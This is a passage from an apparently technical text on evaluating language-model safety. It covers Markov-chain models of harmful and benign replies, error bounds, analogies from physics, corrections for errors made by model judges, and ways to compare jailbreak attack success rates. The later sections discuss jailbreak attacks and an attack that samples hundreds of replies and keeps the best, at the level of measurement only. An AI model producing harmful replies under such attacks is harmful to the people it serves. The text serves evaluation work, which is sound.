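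Symmetry can remove a lot of detail. Chakraborty (2026), in *Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics*, applies it to the Ehrenfest urn, a simple model of a gas spreading between two containers. At each step, a randomly chosen ball moves to the other urn. With 100 balls there are 2¹⁰⁰ microstates, but the number of balls in the first urn is a Markov chain with only 101 states. If the first urn holds k balls, the count falls by one with probability k/100 and otherwise rises by one, regardless of which balls they are. By Chakraborty's formulas, specifying the microstate takes 100 bits in the long run, while specifying the count takes about 4.4, and the other 95.6 bits don't help predict the count.

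The argument depends on the balls being interchangeable. Atay and colleagues consider a population of agents who hold one of two opinions and copy one another. If every agent is equally likely to copy any other, the number who hold the first opinion is a Markov chain. If the population consists of two communities whose members mostly copy their own side, that number is no longer a Markov chain, because it can be the same when both communities are split as when each is unanimous and they disagree with each other. Counting the holders of the first opinion separately in each community restores the Markov property. With 50 agents in each community, this requires 51 × 51 = 2,601 classes instead of 101.

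Lumpability doesn't require symmetry, though. In the altered R, W, H chain, a firm refusal is much more likely than a wavering one to be followed by a firm refusal, so swapping the two would change the chain. Yet both are equally likely to be followed by harm. Without a symmetry, such an equality must have another explanation or be a coincidence.

### The condition for a language model

For a language model, the microstate is the text in its context window, plus the state of the environment if the model is an agent. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that picking the next word is a separate step from computing the probabilities, so the condition applies to a model together with its sampling settings.

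Let h(c, u) be the chance that the next reply is harmful if the context is c and the user sends message u. It is the sum of the probabilities of all the replies that count as harmful. The labels "harmful" and "benign" have their own dynamics if and only if

h(c, u) = h(c′, u)

for every allowed message u and every two contexts c and c′ whose latest label is the same.

An application that wipes the context after every reply meets this condition exactly, provided nothing else carries over. The chance of harm then depends only on the new message, so it is the same for every context, whether labeled harmful or benign. The current label therefore doesn't help predict the next one.

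If the context remains, exact equality is very unlikely. Grimmett and Holmes (2025), in *Coalescence in Markov Chains*, consider a transition matrix whose entries are independent random draws, scaled so that each row sums to one. For a class with at least two states that isn't the whole chain, the probability that two of its states have exactly the same chance of staying in the class is zero. A trained model's transition probabilities are not independent random draws, and safety training might push the chance of harm close to zero in most benign contexts. That would bring the values of h closer together, but nothing in the training makes them equal, and values near zero can still differ by a large factor, such as 0.01% and 1%.

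Symmetry does little to justify the benign label. Changing a customer's name in a transcript may hardly affect the chance of harm, but the model computes its probabilities from the actual tokens, so even this change will usually shift them slightly. A name change also links only contexts that were already nearly the same. To justify the label, a symmetry would have to map firm refusals to wavering ones without changing the model's behaviour, but the model behaves differently after a firm refusal than after a wavering one.

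The condition is even stricter if the model always picks the most probable token. Each context and message then lead to a single reply, so h is either 0 or 1. For the labels to be lumpable, any message that draws a harmful reply in one benign context would have to draw one in every benign context. A single jailbreak that works in some benign contexts but not in others violates this condition.

Atay and colleagues conclude that simplified descriptions of models with many interacting agents are Markov only in exceptional cases, and Chakraborty notes that a generic partition of a Markov chain is not lumpable. An evaluator can assume that the partition into "harmful" and "benign" is not lumpable either, and measure how much h varies within each class. A benign class may still support a useful forecast over a few turns if the chance of harm within it ranges from 2% to 3%, but it needs splitting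 if the range is 2% to 30%.

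## How much error an approximate label causes, and at what time scale

When an evaluator's classes break the exact condition, how far wrong a forecast can go, and after how many turns, depends on what is being forecast. Small differences within a class cause limited error in a forecast of the share of harmful replies at a given turn, because errors from earlier turns fade. They cause much more error in a forecast of whether a conversation will contain any harmful reply.

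### A bound on the harmful rate

Let a be the forecaster's figure for the chance of harm after a benign reply and b the figure after a harmful one, so the carry-over is λ = b − a. The true chance may vary between microstates, but it lies within ε of a for every benign microstate and within ε of b for every harmful one. If the forecast share of harmful replies at turn t is fₜ, the forecast for the next turn is

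fₜ₊₁ = (1 − fₜ) a + fₜ b = a + λ fₜ

The true share rₜ follows the same rule with aₜ and bₜ in place of a and b. These are the average chances of harm over the benign and harmful microstates that conversations occupy at turn t. Subtracting the forecast from the truth gives

rₜ₊₁ − fₜ₊₁ = λ (rₜ − fₜ) + (1 − rₜ)(aₜ − a) + rₜ (bₜ − b)

An average of numbers that all lie within ε of a also lies within ε of a, so the last two terms together cannot exceed ε in size. Each turn multiplies the old error by λ and adds at most ε. If the forecast starts from the correct share, its error t turns later satisfies

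|rₜ − fₜ| ≤ ε (1 + |λ| + |λ|² + … + |λ|ᵗ⁻¹) ≤ ε / (1 − |λ|)

With ε = 0.05 and λ = 0.57, which is the carry-over of refusals on one dataset in *Old Habits Die Hard*, the error never exceeds 0.05 / 0.43, or about 0.12. The bound grows with the carry-over:

| Turns ahead | Largest error, λ = 0 | Largest error, λ = 0.57 | Largest error, λ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
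| 5 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.44 |
| No limit | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.50 |

At λ = 0.57 the error nearly reaches its maximum by the fifth turn, while at λ = 0.9 it is still growing after twenty turns.

Johndrow and Mattingly (2017) prove a general version of this bound for two chains on the same states in *Coupling and Decoupling to bound an approximating Markov Chain*. If the chains' next-step probabilities differ by at most ε, and one step removes at least a fraction α of the difference between any two starting points, then their long-run distributions differ by at most ε/α. In a two-class chain, α is 1 − |λ|, which gives the same bound. The derivation above doesn't require the true labels to form a Markov chain, since it uses only averages over whatever microstates are present.

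Without such forgetting, errors can add up without limit. *Formal Error Bounds for the State Space Reduction of Markov Chains* (Michel and Siegle, 2024) shows that for any partition, the error after k steps is at most the error in the starting distribution plus k times the largest error that one step can add. This bound covers the full distribution over microstates, which is harder to forecast than the rate of harmful behavior. If the error grew linearly with ε = 0.05, it would reach 100 percentage points after 20 turns, making the forecast worthless.

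An error of 0.12 can also be large compared with the harmful share being forecast. With a = 0.05 and b = 0.62, the long-run forecast is a / (1 − λ) = 0.05 / 0.43, which is also about 0.12, so with ε = 0.05 the true share could be anywhere from zero to 23%. For any positive λ, the largest long-run error is a fraction ε/a of the forecast, so an evaluator of a model that seldom does harm should compare ε with a. If the benign class ranges from 2% to 3%, then ε = 0.005 and a = 0.025, and the long-run error is at most a fifth of the forecast, provided the harmful class varies no more than that. For a range of 2% to 30%, the fraction is nearly nine tenths.

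The bound matters most when the evaluator applies the forecast to new conversations. On the data that supplied a and b, a fitted chain gets the long-run rate right however much the microstates differ. In the previous section's first chain, whose states are firm refusal, wavering refusal and harmful reply, harm follows 2% of firm refusals and 30% of wavering ones. Over the long run, harm follows 6.3% of all benign replies and 50% of harmful ones. A two-class chain with these figures forecasts a harmful rate of 11.25%, which is exactly the true rate because the number of moves into harm equals the number of moves out of it in any long record. Comparing a fitted chain's forecast with the average rate in the same long transcripts therefore checks only the arithmetic.

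### The chance of at least one harmful reply

Many safety claims concern a whole conversation, for example that an assistant will get through 20 turns without a harmful reply. If each reply has a 5% chance of being harmful when no earlier reply was, the chance of at least one harmful reply in 20 turns is 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%. With ε = 0.03, the true chance per turn could be anywhere from 2% to 8%, so the chance over 20 turns could be anywhere from 33% to 81%. By contrast, if λ were 0.57, the same ε would keep the share of harmful replies at any single turn within 7 percentage points of the forecast.

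| Turns | Forecast at 5% per turn | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 2% | 8% |
| 5 | 23% | 10% | 34% |
| 20 | 64% | 33% | 81% |
| 50 | 92% | 64% | 98% |
| 100 | 99% | 87% | almost 100% |

The carry-over doesn't reduce the error here, because a conversation with no harmful reply so far has always been in the benign class, so b never enters the calculation. The range of forecasts is widest after about 1/a turns, which is 20 in this example. In much shorter conversations harm is unlikely for all the possible values of a, and in much longer ones it is nearly certain. To get the 20-turn forecast within five percentage points of the truth, the evaluator would need an ε of about 0.006.

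Johndrow and Mattingly's method explains the contrast. They run two chains side by side and link their random draws so that the chains agree as often as possible. At each step the chains separate with probability at most ε, but they can also meet again, so they spend only a limited share of the time apart. This limits the error in a forecast of averages. An event such as the first harmful reply depends on the whole path, so a single separation before it happens can make the forecast wrong. Johndrow and Mattingly bound the error for such events by ε times the expected number of steps until the outcome is settled. In the example, that number is 12.8 turns, because many conversations reach harm before the twentieth turn. The bound is therefore 0.03 × 12.8 = 0.384, or about 38 percentage points, and the largest actual error is 31 percentage points.

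If some conversations are persistently riskier than others, a forecast that applies the average risk at every turn overestimates how many will contain a harmful reply. Suppose half of them have a 2% risk at every turn and half an 8% risk. The average at the first turn is 5%, which would predict a harmful reply within 20 turns in 64% of conversations, but the actual figure is 57%. The riskier conversations tend to reach harm early, and those that remain are safer on average than the forecast assumes. An adversary can make the forecast too low instead by steering each conversation towards the benign contexts where the model is weakest, so a claim that covers adversaries should use the upper end of the range of risk across benign contexts.

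### What the microstate and past labels add to a forecast

Both bounds start from the worst microstate in a class, which an evaluator can rarely identify. Information measures describe the average case instead. Rosas and colleagues define informational closure, the condition that microstates do not improve forecasts of the labels, by

I(labels so far; next L labels) = I(microstates so far; next L labels) for every L

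where I is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The equation compares the microstates with the entire record of labels. A forecast from the present label alone loses both of the parts that Atay and colleagues separate, the one that earlier labels could supply and the one that they can't. With H again for uncertainty in bits,

H(next | present label) − H(next | present microstate)
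= [H(next | present label) − H(next | all labels so far)]
+ [H(next | all labels so far) − H(next | present microstate)]

where "next" is the next label. The difference on the left is the quantity that Amjad and colleagues use to measure distance from lumpability. Geiger (2022), in *Information-Theoretic Reduction of Markov Chains*, surveys methods that search for partitions that make it small. In long-run data, the bracket with the present label is zero if the labels form a Markov chain, and the other is zero if they are informationally closed.

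Once the chain of firm refusals, wavering refusals and harmful replies has run for a long time, the present label leaves 0.41 bits of uncertainty about the next. Knowing the microstate would remove 0.075 of those bits, but knowing every earlier label would remove only 0.003. A test for memory in the labels would therefore miss more than 95% of the information lost by using the label in place of the microstate.

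By Pinsker's inequality, the average squared difference between the chance of harm given the actual microstate and the chance given only the label is at most 0.35 times the bits lost. For a loss of 0.075 bits, the typical (root-mean-square) difference is therefore at most 16 percentage points. The actual difference here is 9.5 points. Both figures describe typical conversations, so neither can replace ε in a claim about adversaries or rare contexts.

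How long the missing information matters depends on how quickly the chain forgets it. In the same example, the chance of harm a given number of turns ahead is:

| Turns ahead | After a firm refusal | After a wavering refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 30% |
| 2 | 5% | 28% |
| 3 | 8% | 22% |
| 5 | 10% | 15% |
| No limit | 11% | 11% |

The difference soon shrinks by about 40% per turn, so knowing the kind of refusal is useful for the next two or three turns and nearly useless after ten. Geiger describes a related theorem by Lindqvist: if a chain can reach every state and doesn't cycle, then after a long time its class contains as much information about where it started as its microstate does, because neither contains any. Information may last far longer in a conversation, since a permission that the user mentions at turn three is still in the model's context at turn thirty unless it has dropped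 out of the window.

### Renormalization and the lag test

Physicists use renormalization to find out systematically which details matter at longer scales. It is easiest to follow in the Ising model, a simplified magnet in which each point of a grid has a spin that is either up or down and neighbouring spins tend to align. *Monte Carlo, blocking, and inference* (2024) describes the usual steps. The physicist divides the grid into square blocks and replaces each block with one spin, up or down according to the majority. The physicist then shrinks the new grid until neighbouring blocks are as far apart as the original spins were, and measures the same quantities again. Repeating the procedure shows how the description changes with scale, including which quantities fade away and which persist.

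A simpler version keeps some of the spins and averages over the rest. For a single line of spins, *Introduction to renormalization* keeps every second spin and notes that the correlations between those spins are unchanged. *Universality in Non-Equilibrium Quantum Systems* (2020) keeps every third spin. If K is the strength of the coupling between neighbours, relative to temperature, the correlation between neighbours is tanh K in the original line and tanh³ K in the coarser one. The coarser line is also an Ising model, but with a weaker coupling.

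A conversation is also a one-dimensional sequence, with turns in place of spins. Majority voting would be a poor way to coarsen it when harm is rare. If 5% of turns are harmful and independent of one another, only about 0.1% of five-turn blocks have a harmful majority. Keeping only every k-th turn leaves the harmful rate unchanged.

In a true two-class chain, the labels that remain form another two-class chain. A harmful reply raises the chance of harm at the next turn above its long-run level, and each further turn multiplies the excess by λ. The correlation between labels k turns apart is therefore λᵏ, just as the spin correlation went from tanh K to its cube. With λ = 0.57, the correlation falls to 0.32 after two turns, 0.19 after three and 0.06 after five. At a coarse enough scale, the replies look independent, with the same harmful rate as before.

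Fixed differences between conversations behave in another way. Let half of all conversations have a harm rate of 0.1 at every turn and half a rate of 0.9, with independent replies within each conversation. A harmful reply shows that the conversation is probably of the harmful kind, and it shows this equally well for the next turn and for the hundredth. The correlation is 0.64 at every lag. An evaluator who looks only at adjacent turns would fit a two-class chain with λ = 0.64, which predicts a correlation of 0.11 at lag 5. In the chain of firm and wavering refusals the discrepancy is smaller:

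| Turns apart | Fixed differences: actual | Fixed differences: fitted chain | Firm and wavering refusals: actual | Firm and wavering refusals: fitted chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.64 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

Block averages show the same pattern. Suppose we compute the harmful share of each conversation over 100 turns. Under the fitted chain with λ = 0.64, the shares cluster around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.11. With fixed differences between conversations, they cluster around 0.1 and 0.9, and the standard deviation is 0.40. Longer conversations narrow the spread under the fitted chain but barely change it under fixed differences, so the differences between conversations remain after renormalization.

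The lag test is easy to run because it needs only labels, but it can miss important differences. If half of all conversations have a 2% risk of harm per turn and half have an 8% risk, the correlation between labels is only 0.019 at every lag. An evaluator would need roughly 11,000 pairs of turns before an estimate of that size was two standard errors from zero. Yet the chance of at least one harmful turn in 20 is 57%, compared with 64% if every conversation had a 5% risk. A label can also pass at every lag and still fail in deployment. In the previous section's benchmark, the labels formed an exact Markov chain for one mix of refusals but not for another.

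### Where the physics carries over

Renormalization suggests that a coarse description works when the details it omits change quickly. The corresponding idea for Markov chains is a nearly completely decomposable chain, which moves often within groups of states and rarely between them. Such a chain usually stays in a group long enough that where it entered has little effect on where it leaves, so the current group is enough to forecast moves between groups.

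A small change to the refusal example shows how much this can help. Suppose the chance of harm is 1% after a firm refusal and 3% after a wavering one, and each further benign reply is equally likely to be firm or wavering, regardless of earlier replies. The chance of at least one harmful reply in 20 turns is then 32.6% starting from a firm refusal and 33.9% starting from a wavering one. If conversations instead keep the same kind of refusal until harm occurs, the chances are 18% and 46%. Both cases have the same spread in next-turn risk and therefore the same ε. The forecast is accurate in the first, fast-mixing case because aₜ, the average risk in the benign class, settles at 2% after one turn. An evaluator who can show that this average stays steady across turns and starting conditions can use its range in place of the worst-case ε.

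The slow groups need not be harmful and benign, however. Geiger describes methods that find the groups using the eigenvectors of the transition matrix whose eigenvalues are close to 1, since these eigenvectors are nearly constant within each group. If half of conversations have a harm rate of 0.1 and half a rate of 0.9, these methods would find the two kinds of conversation, each of which produces both harmful and benign replies. In real transcripts, the slow variable might similarly be the user's aim, the topic or a stored permission.

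Language models lack the locality that the block method in physics assumes. *Fifty years of Wilsonian renormalization and counting* (2023) traces the method to Leo Kadanoff, who assumed that blocks of spins, like the spins themselves, interact only with their nearest neighbours. The description then keeps the same form at every scale, and a few numbers, such as temperature and magnetic field, are enough to track what changes. In a language model, a reply at turn thirty can depend directly on a sentence from turn one. Nobody has proved that the details of a transcript stop mattering when an evaluator averages over turns, so the evaluator has to check this for each model and application.

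Even for magnets, coarse-graining can create long-range dependence that the original system didn't have. Van Enter (2012) explains how this happens in a two-dimensional Ising model at low temperature, in *On the prevalence of non-Gibbsian states in mathematical physics*. The coarse-graining keeps every second spin in both directions, which leaves a quarter of them visible. Suppose the visible spins around the centre are fixed in an alternating pattern of up and down. Their pulls on the hidden spins cancel, so the hidden spins are free to align with one another, and they take their direction from the visible spins outside the pattern. The visible spin at the centre follows the hidden ones, so it depends strongly on spins that are arbitrarily far away, even though every visible spin in between is fixed.

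*Regularity Properties and Pathologies of Position-Space Renormalization-Group Transformations* proves that no reasonable short-range interaction can describe the visible spins when the coupling is above about 1.73 times the critical strength and there is no magnetic field. Van Enter adds that the problem disappears at high temperatures, that he expects most patterns of visible spins not to cause it, and that most predictions about phase transitions still hold. The result shows that a coarse description can fail, but it gives no reason to expect that most of them do.

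Labels can show the same effect in a simpler case, the conversations with harm rates of 0.1 and 0.9. If a conversation's last ten labels are five harmful and five benign, they are equally likely under either rate, so they give no evidence about which kind of conversation it is. The forecast then depends on the label before them. The next reply is harmful with probability 82% if that label was harmful and 18% if it was benign. The same would be true with a thousand balanced labels in between. Such balanced records are rare, but they show that no fixed number of past labels is enough to recover the full effect of the hidden difference.

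### Detailed balance in language-model agents

One study has tested a property from equilibrium physics on language models directly. A process has detailed balance if, in the long run, it moves from any state f to any state g as often as it moves back:

π(f) P(f → g) = π(g) P(g → f)

where π is the long-run share of time in each state. Chakraborty illustrates this with a reaction in a beaker. At equilibrium the reaction runs forward as fast as it runs in reverse. A chemist can also hold the concentrations constant by feeding in one substance and removing the other, but then there is a steady net flow and no detailed balance. The two beakers look the same to someone who measures only the concentrations.

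In *Detailed Balance in Large-Language-Model-Driven Agents*, Song, Cao and colleagues (2025) gave models a word whose letters add up to 100, counting A as 1 and Z as 26, and asked for another such word. Each answer could then be used as the next prompt. In 20,000 attempts per model, Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced five valid words and Gemini 2.5 Flash thirteen, while GPT-5 Nano produced 645, enough to test for detailed balance. In a process with detailed balance, the transition probabilities around any loop of states multiply to the same number in both directions. For 140 loops of three words, the two products agreed within sampling error.

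Song and colleagues also studied an agent that searches for formulas to fit a dataset, recording 50,228 transitions between 7,484 formulas. Detailed balance implies that each state has a potential, and that the difference in potential between two states determines how much more likely a move is in one direction than in the other. They estimated these potentials and correlated the differences with the observed ratios of forward to backward probabilities. The correlation was 0.92 for the formula agent and 0.77 for GPT-5 Nano's words. It was 0.58, 0.79 and 0.84 for three further tasks with Qwen2.5-72B, and 0.37 and 0.43 for agents whose states were random strings of digits.

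These results are good evidence of a tendency towards detailed balance in the two largest experiments. The evidence from the smaller tasks is weaker, because the correlations of 0.79 and 0.84 rest on only 15 and 7 pairs of states. In the 7-pair task, the same fitting procedure gave a correlation of 0.52 even after Song and colleagues scrambled the transitions. The tasks also differ from a conversation. In the word tasks, the prompt contained only the current word and fixed instructions, so there was no earlier text for a summary to leave out.

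An evaluator cannot validate a harmful–benign label by testing for detailed balance, because every stationary two-state chain has it. With only two states, each move from benign to harmful must be followed by a move back before the next one can occur, so the numbers of moves in the two directions differ by at most one, however long the record is. This is true even when the two labels don't form a Markov chain.

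In the chain of firm refusals, wavering refusals and harmful replies, the model tends to waver before it does harm and to return from harm straight to firm refusals. The loop from firm to wavering to harmful and back to firm has probability 0.08 × 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.0072, while the reverse loop has probability 0.02 × 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.0012. Once a judge labels both kinds of refusal benign, moves into and out of harm each make up 5.6% of all transitions, and the direction of the loop can no longer be seen.

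With three or more classes the test can fail, but it still doesn't test for lumpability. In the previous section's altered chain, where both kinds of refusal lead to harm 5% of the time, the probabilities for the next label depend only on the current label, even though the three microstates lack detailed balance. The conversations with fixed harm rates of 0.1 and 0.9 have detailed balance between their microstates, because each reply is independent of the last, but their labels fail the lag test at every lag beyond the first.

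## Correcting classifier errors before comparing rates

Every calculation so far has assumed that the judge labels each reply correctly. Real judges make mistakes, which can change a measured harm rate by a large factor or reverse the ranking of two models. The mistakes can also make labels seem to depend on the distant past when the replies don't.

### From the judge's rate to the true rate

A judge's sensitivity is the share of truly harmful replies that it labels harmful. Its specificity is the share of truly benign replies that it labels benign. If θ is the true share of harmful replies, the share that the judge labels harmful is on average

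observed rate = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use the example of a judge with sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.7. They count correct answers rather than harmful replies, but the arithmetic is the same. The observed rate is then 0.3 + 0.6θ:

| True harmful rate | Rate the judge reports |
|---|---|
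| 0% | 30% |
| 10% | 36% |
| 20% | 42% |
| 75% | 75% |
| 100% | 90% |

A model that does harm in 20% of its replies does so twice as often as a model that does harm in 10%, but the judge flags it only one sixth more often. Most replies from both models are benign, so false alarms make up most of what the judge flags.

Solving the equation for θ gives the corrected rate:

θ = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

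An observed rate of 36% becomes (0.36 − 0.3) / 0.6 = 10%. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. The denominator, known as Youden's J, measures how much more often the judge flags a harmful reply than a benign one. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose labels are unrelated to harm.

### How many human labels the correction takes

The evaluator has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from replies that humans have labelled, and the confidence interval must include the uncertainty in those estimates. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected rate as

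[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/m₀ + θ² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/m₁ ] / J²

Here p is the observed rate over n judge-labelled replies, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of benign and harmful replies in the human-labelled sample.

Suppose the judge above flags 36% of 1,000 replies, and humans label another 200 replies from the same model, 180 as benign and 20 as harmful. The 95% interval for the true rate is 5% to 15% if the evaluator treats the judge's error rates as exactly known, but 0% to 21% if the evaluator includes the uncertainty in those error rates. More than three quarters of the variance comes from the estimate of specificity, so when harm is rare, human labels on benign replies are the most useful. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten labels of each kind and using the results to decide how to divide the rest.

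This uncertainty matters most when a model has to meet a safety limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) converts the limit on true harm into the rate at which the judge would flag replies, then lowers that rate to allow for sampling error, including error in the estimates of the judge's error rates. In the example, a limit of 10% true harm corresponds to a flag rate of 36%. To keep the chance of passing an unsafe model at 5%, the model passes only if the judge flags fewer than 30.3% of its replies. But this judge flags 30% of replies from a model that never does harm, so only an almost harmless model would be likely to pass. If the evaluator knew the judge's error rates exactly, the cut-off would be 33.5%.

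A random sample of the model's own replies also allows a more precise estimate. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare the correction above with prediction-powered inference, which uses the human labels to measure how much the judge overstates the rate on average. Both have the same form:

estimate = human rate on the sample + w × (judge's rate on the other replies − judge's rate on the sample)

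If the judge flags more of the other replies than of the sample, the other replies are probably more harmful than the sample, and the estimate moves up. The weight w determines by how much. For the same 200 human labels and 1,000 judge labels, their formulas give these margins around a true rate of 10%:

| Weight w | Method | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Human labels only | ± 4.2 points |
| 0.2 | Prediction-powered inference with the best weight | ± 3.9 points |
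| 1 | Plain prediction-powered inference | ± 7.0 points |
| 1.67 (1/J) | Correction by sensitivity and specificity | ± 11.4 points |

A thousand labels from this judge add almost nothing to 200 human labels, and the classical correction makes the estimate much less precise than the human labels alone. By Lee and colleagues' criterion, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs about 93% on both for the correction to improve on human labels alone when the true rate is 10%, and about 99% when it is 1%. None of the seven judges they tested met the criterion on Chatbot Arena, a benchmark of human preferences between two replies, though GPT-4.1-mini met it on an easier benchmark.

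The one advantage of the classical correction is that it stays accurate when the human-labelled sample contains a different share of harm from the replies under test, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both. Safety teams often build such samples by collecting harmful examples on purpose. If half of the sample is harmful, the judge flags 60% of it, an overstatement of 10 points. Plain prediction-powered inference would subtract those 10 points from the observed 36% to get 26%, while the classical correction still gives 10%. An evaluator should therefore use the weighted estimate if they can draw a fresh random sample from each model, and the classical correction if they must reuse an old sample.

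Harm rates measured by a judge need correcting even when the judge's agreement with humans is high. Suppose two models each do harm in 1% of replies, and the judge's sensitivity is 0.9 for both, but its specificity is 0.99 on one model and 0.96 on the other. The judge agrees with humans on 99% of replies from the first model and 96% from the second. Yet the measured harm rates are 1.9% and 4.9%, and with 1,000 replies per model this difference would be highly significant on a standard test. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) found in simulations that for many measures of agreement on numeric scores, the risk of such false findings was greatest when agreement was "almost perfect". Arawjo advises never running tests on raw judge scores, and his software reports no corrected statistics with fewer than 15 human labels.

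### When correction fails

The correction divides by J, so it becomes unstable when J is close to zero. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, shows how this can happen with a judge that seems good at catching errors. Ghafouri took correct runs of agents working with electronic health records and inserted one error into a copy of each, for example by deleting a required laboratory check before an order. Six language-model judges then assessed 416 faulty runs and the correct originals. For each judge, J is the share of faulty runs it flags minus the share of correct runs it flags.

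When the judges saw only the task and the agent's final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct runs. For errors that left the answer unchanged, J was −0.01, because the judges received the same text for both versions. No number of human labels could turn those verdicts into a harm rate. When the judges also saw the agent's actions and the data that the record system returned, J rose to 0.81 for the same errors, and the share of correct runs flagged fell to 7%. An evaluator whose judge lacks this evidence should provide it before trying a statistical correction.

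A judge can also be adequate on average but make different errors on different models. For example, if two models both have a true harm rate of 10%, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 on both but a specificity of 0.70 on the first and 0.75 on the second, the observed rates are 36% and 31.5%. Correcting both with the first model's sensitivity and specificity gives 10% and 2.5%. This widens the false difference from 4.5 to 7.5 percentage points and makes the first model look four times as harmful as the second, though they are equally safe.

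Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a more extreme case in real data. Two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions, and another model judged whether the answers were correct. J was 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. Gemma was in fact more accurate by 4.8 percentage points:

| Method | Gemma's estimated lead | 95% interval |
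|---|---|---|
| Raw judge labels | −12.7 points | −17 to −8 |
| Classical correction, error rates shared | −33 points | −49 to −19 |
| Classical correction, separate error rates | −0.2 points | −64 to +53 |
| Weighted estimate, separate human labels | +14.9 points | +6 to +24 |

Applying the same error rates to both models produced a confident estimate with the wrong sign. Estimating the rates separately avoided the false confidence, but the interval was too wide to be useful. The weighted estimate had the right sign, but its interval missed the true value. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between them, with intervals. These figures can reveal a problem with a comparison, but they can't establish that the comparison is sound. On mathematics questions, the models were practically tied and the interval for the difference in J included zero, yet the shared correction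 put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded a tie.

A judge's errors can differ between models even when the model's identity is hidden, because models write differently and agents take different routes. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an analysis of three judges of web-agent success. Their sensitivity was 0.84–0.88 on the shortest third of runs and 0.18–0.48 on the longest third, so an agent that works in longer runs would lose credit for many of its successes. If judges of harm showed the same pattern, long interactions would look safest, even though *BLINDSPOT* found that unsafe actions tend to come late.

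Ameur and colleagues derive the error that remains after correction:

[ θ(s − s₀) + (1 − θ)(t₀ − t) ] / J₀

where s and t are the judge's average sensitivity and specificity on the agent under test, and s₀, t₀ and J₀ are the values from the sample used for correction. In the example of two equally safe models, this is 0.9 × (0.70 − 0.75) / 0.6 = −7.5 points, the difference between 2.5% and 10%. Asking the same judge several times and taking the majority isn't a general remedy, because it makes the judge more consistently wrong on the runs where it usually errs.

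They recommend that humans check a random sample of each agent's runs, where every run has a known probability of selection. The evaluator predicts the human label for all runs from the judge's verdict and features such as length, then adds up the predictions. For each run a human checks, the evaluator subtracts the prediction from the human label, divides the difference by the run's probability of selection, and adds the result to the sum. Dividing the sum by the number of runs gives an unbiased estimate of the agent's rate, even if the predictions are poor. In simulations with four agents, the classical correction was off by as much as 24.5 points and never ranked all four correctly in 250 attempts, although it used the exact average error rates of the calibration sample. Random checks kept the bias below 0.3 points. The simulations were partly synthetic, but random selection removes the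 bias however realistic they were.

Evaluators who look at the results after every check and stop once the results seem decisive need wider intervals. Among 200 simulated sequences, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true rate at every look in only 53.5% of the sequences, while intervals designed for repeated looks did so in 99.5%.

Attacks on safety training can also change a judge's error rates. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) used human labels for 6,642 replies that four models gave to HarmBench requests under five kinds of attack. On samples with equal numbers of harmful and benign replies, several judges did little better than chance. The HarmBench classifier was right about 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's replies to unmodified requests and up to 58% of those from a larger Gemma model. These were hard cases, since another judge had flagged every reply that the humans saw. The figures therefore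 don't contradict the 93% agreement that Mazeika and colleagues reported on their validation set. But a judge's decisions about doubtful replies are the ones that can inflate an attack's success rate.

The paper corrects success rates by multiplying them by precision, the share of flagged replies that are truly harmful. On one model, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after correction. That attack kept the highest-scoring of many replies, so it also kept the judge's false alarms. Multiplying by precision removes false alarms but doesn't restore harmful replies that the judge missed. When 10% of replies are truly harmful, the judge with sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.7 flags 36% of them all, with a precision of 25%. The corrected rate is 36% × 25% = 9%, slightly below the true rate.

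### Two conditions for comparing attack success rates

Even with correct labels, comparing two rates is not meaningful if they measure different things. Chouldechova and colleagues treat an attack success rate as an estimate of a probability, which depends on the success criterion, the requests of interest and the attacker's means. They consider a comparison meaningful when the two probabilities are worth comparing (conceptual coherence) and the observed rates measure them accurately (measurement validity).

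Chouldechova and colleagues illustrate a failure of coherence with a study that reported success rates of 89% for its own attack and 31% for an older one. For the new attack, the researchers generated 392 replies to each request and used a scoring model to pick the one to judge. For the older attack, they generated only one. An attack with a 1% chance of success per reply has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 replies, so much of the gap could come from the number of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing two-year survival under one medical treatment with three-year survival under another. A perfect judge would not fix the problem, because the two rates would still measure different quantities.

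Like Nguyen and colleagues, Chouldechova and colleagues tested repetition without any attack. In a published comparison of 17 attacks, the best succeeded on 88% of requests to Llama 2 7B, counting a request as successful if any of about 50 attempts worked. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent the model the same requests unmodified and sampled 50 replies to each, at least one reply was judged harmful for 83% of the requests. They used a different judge, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but a new attack clearly has to beat simple repetition under the same counting rule.

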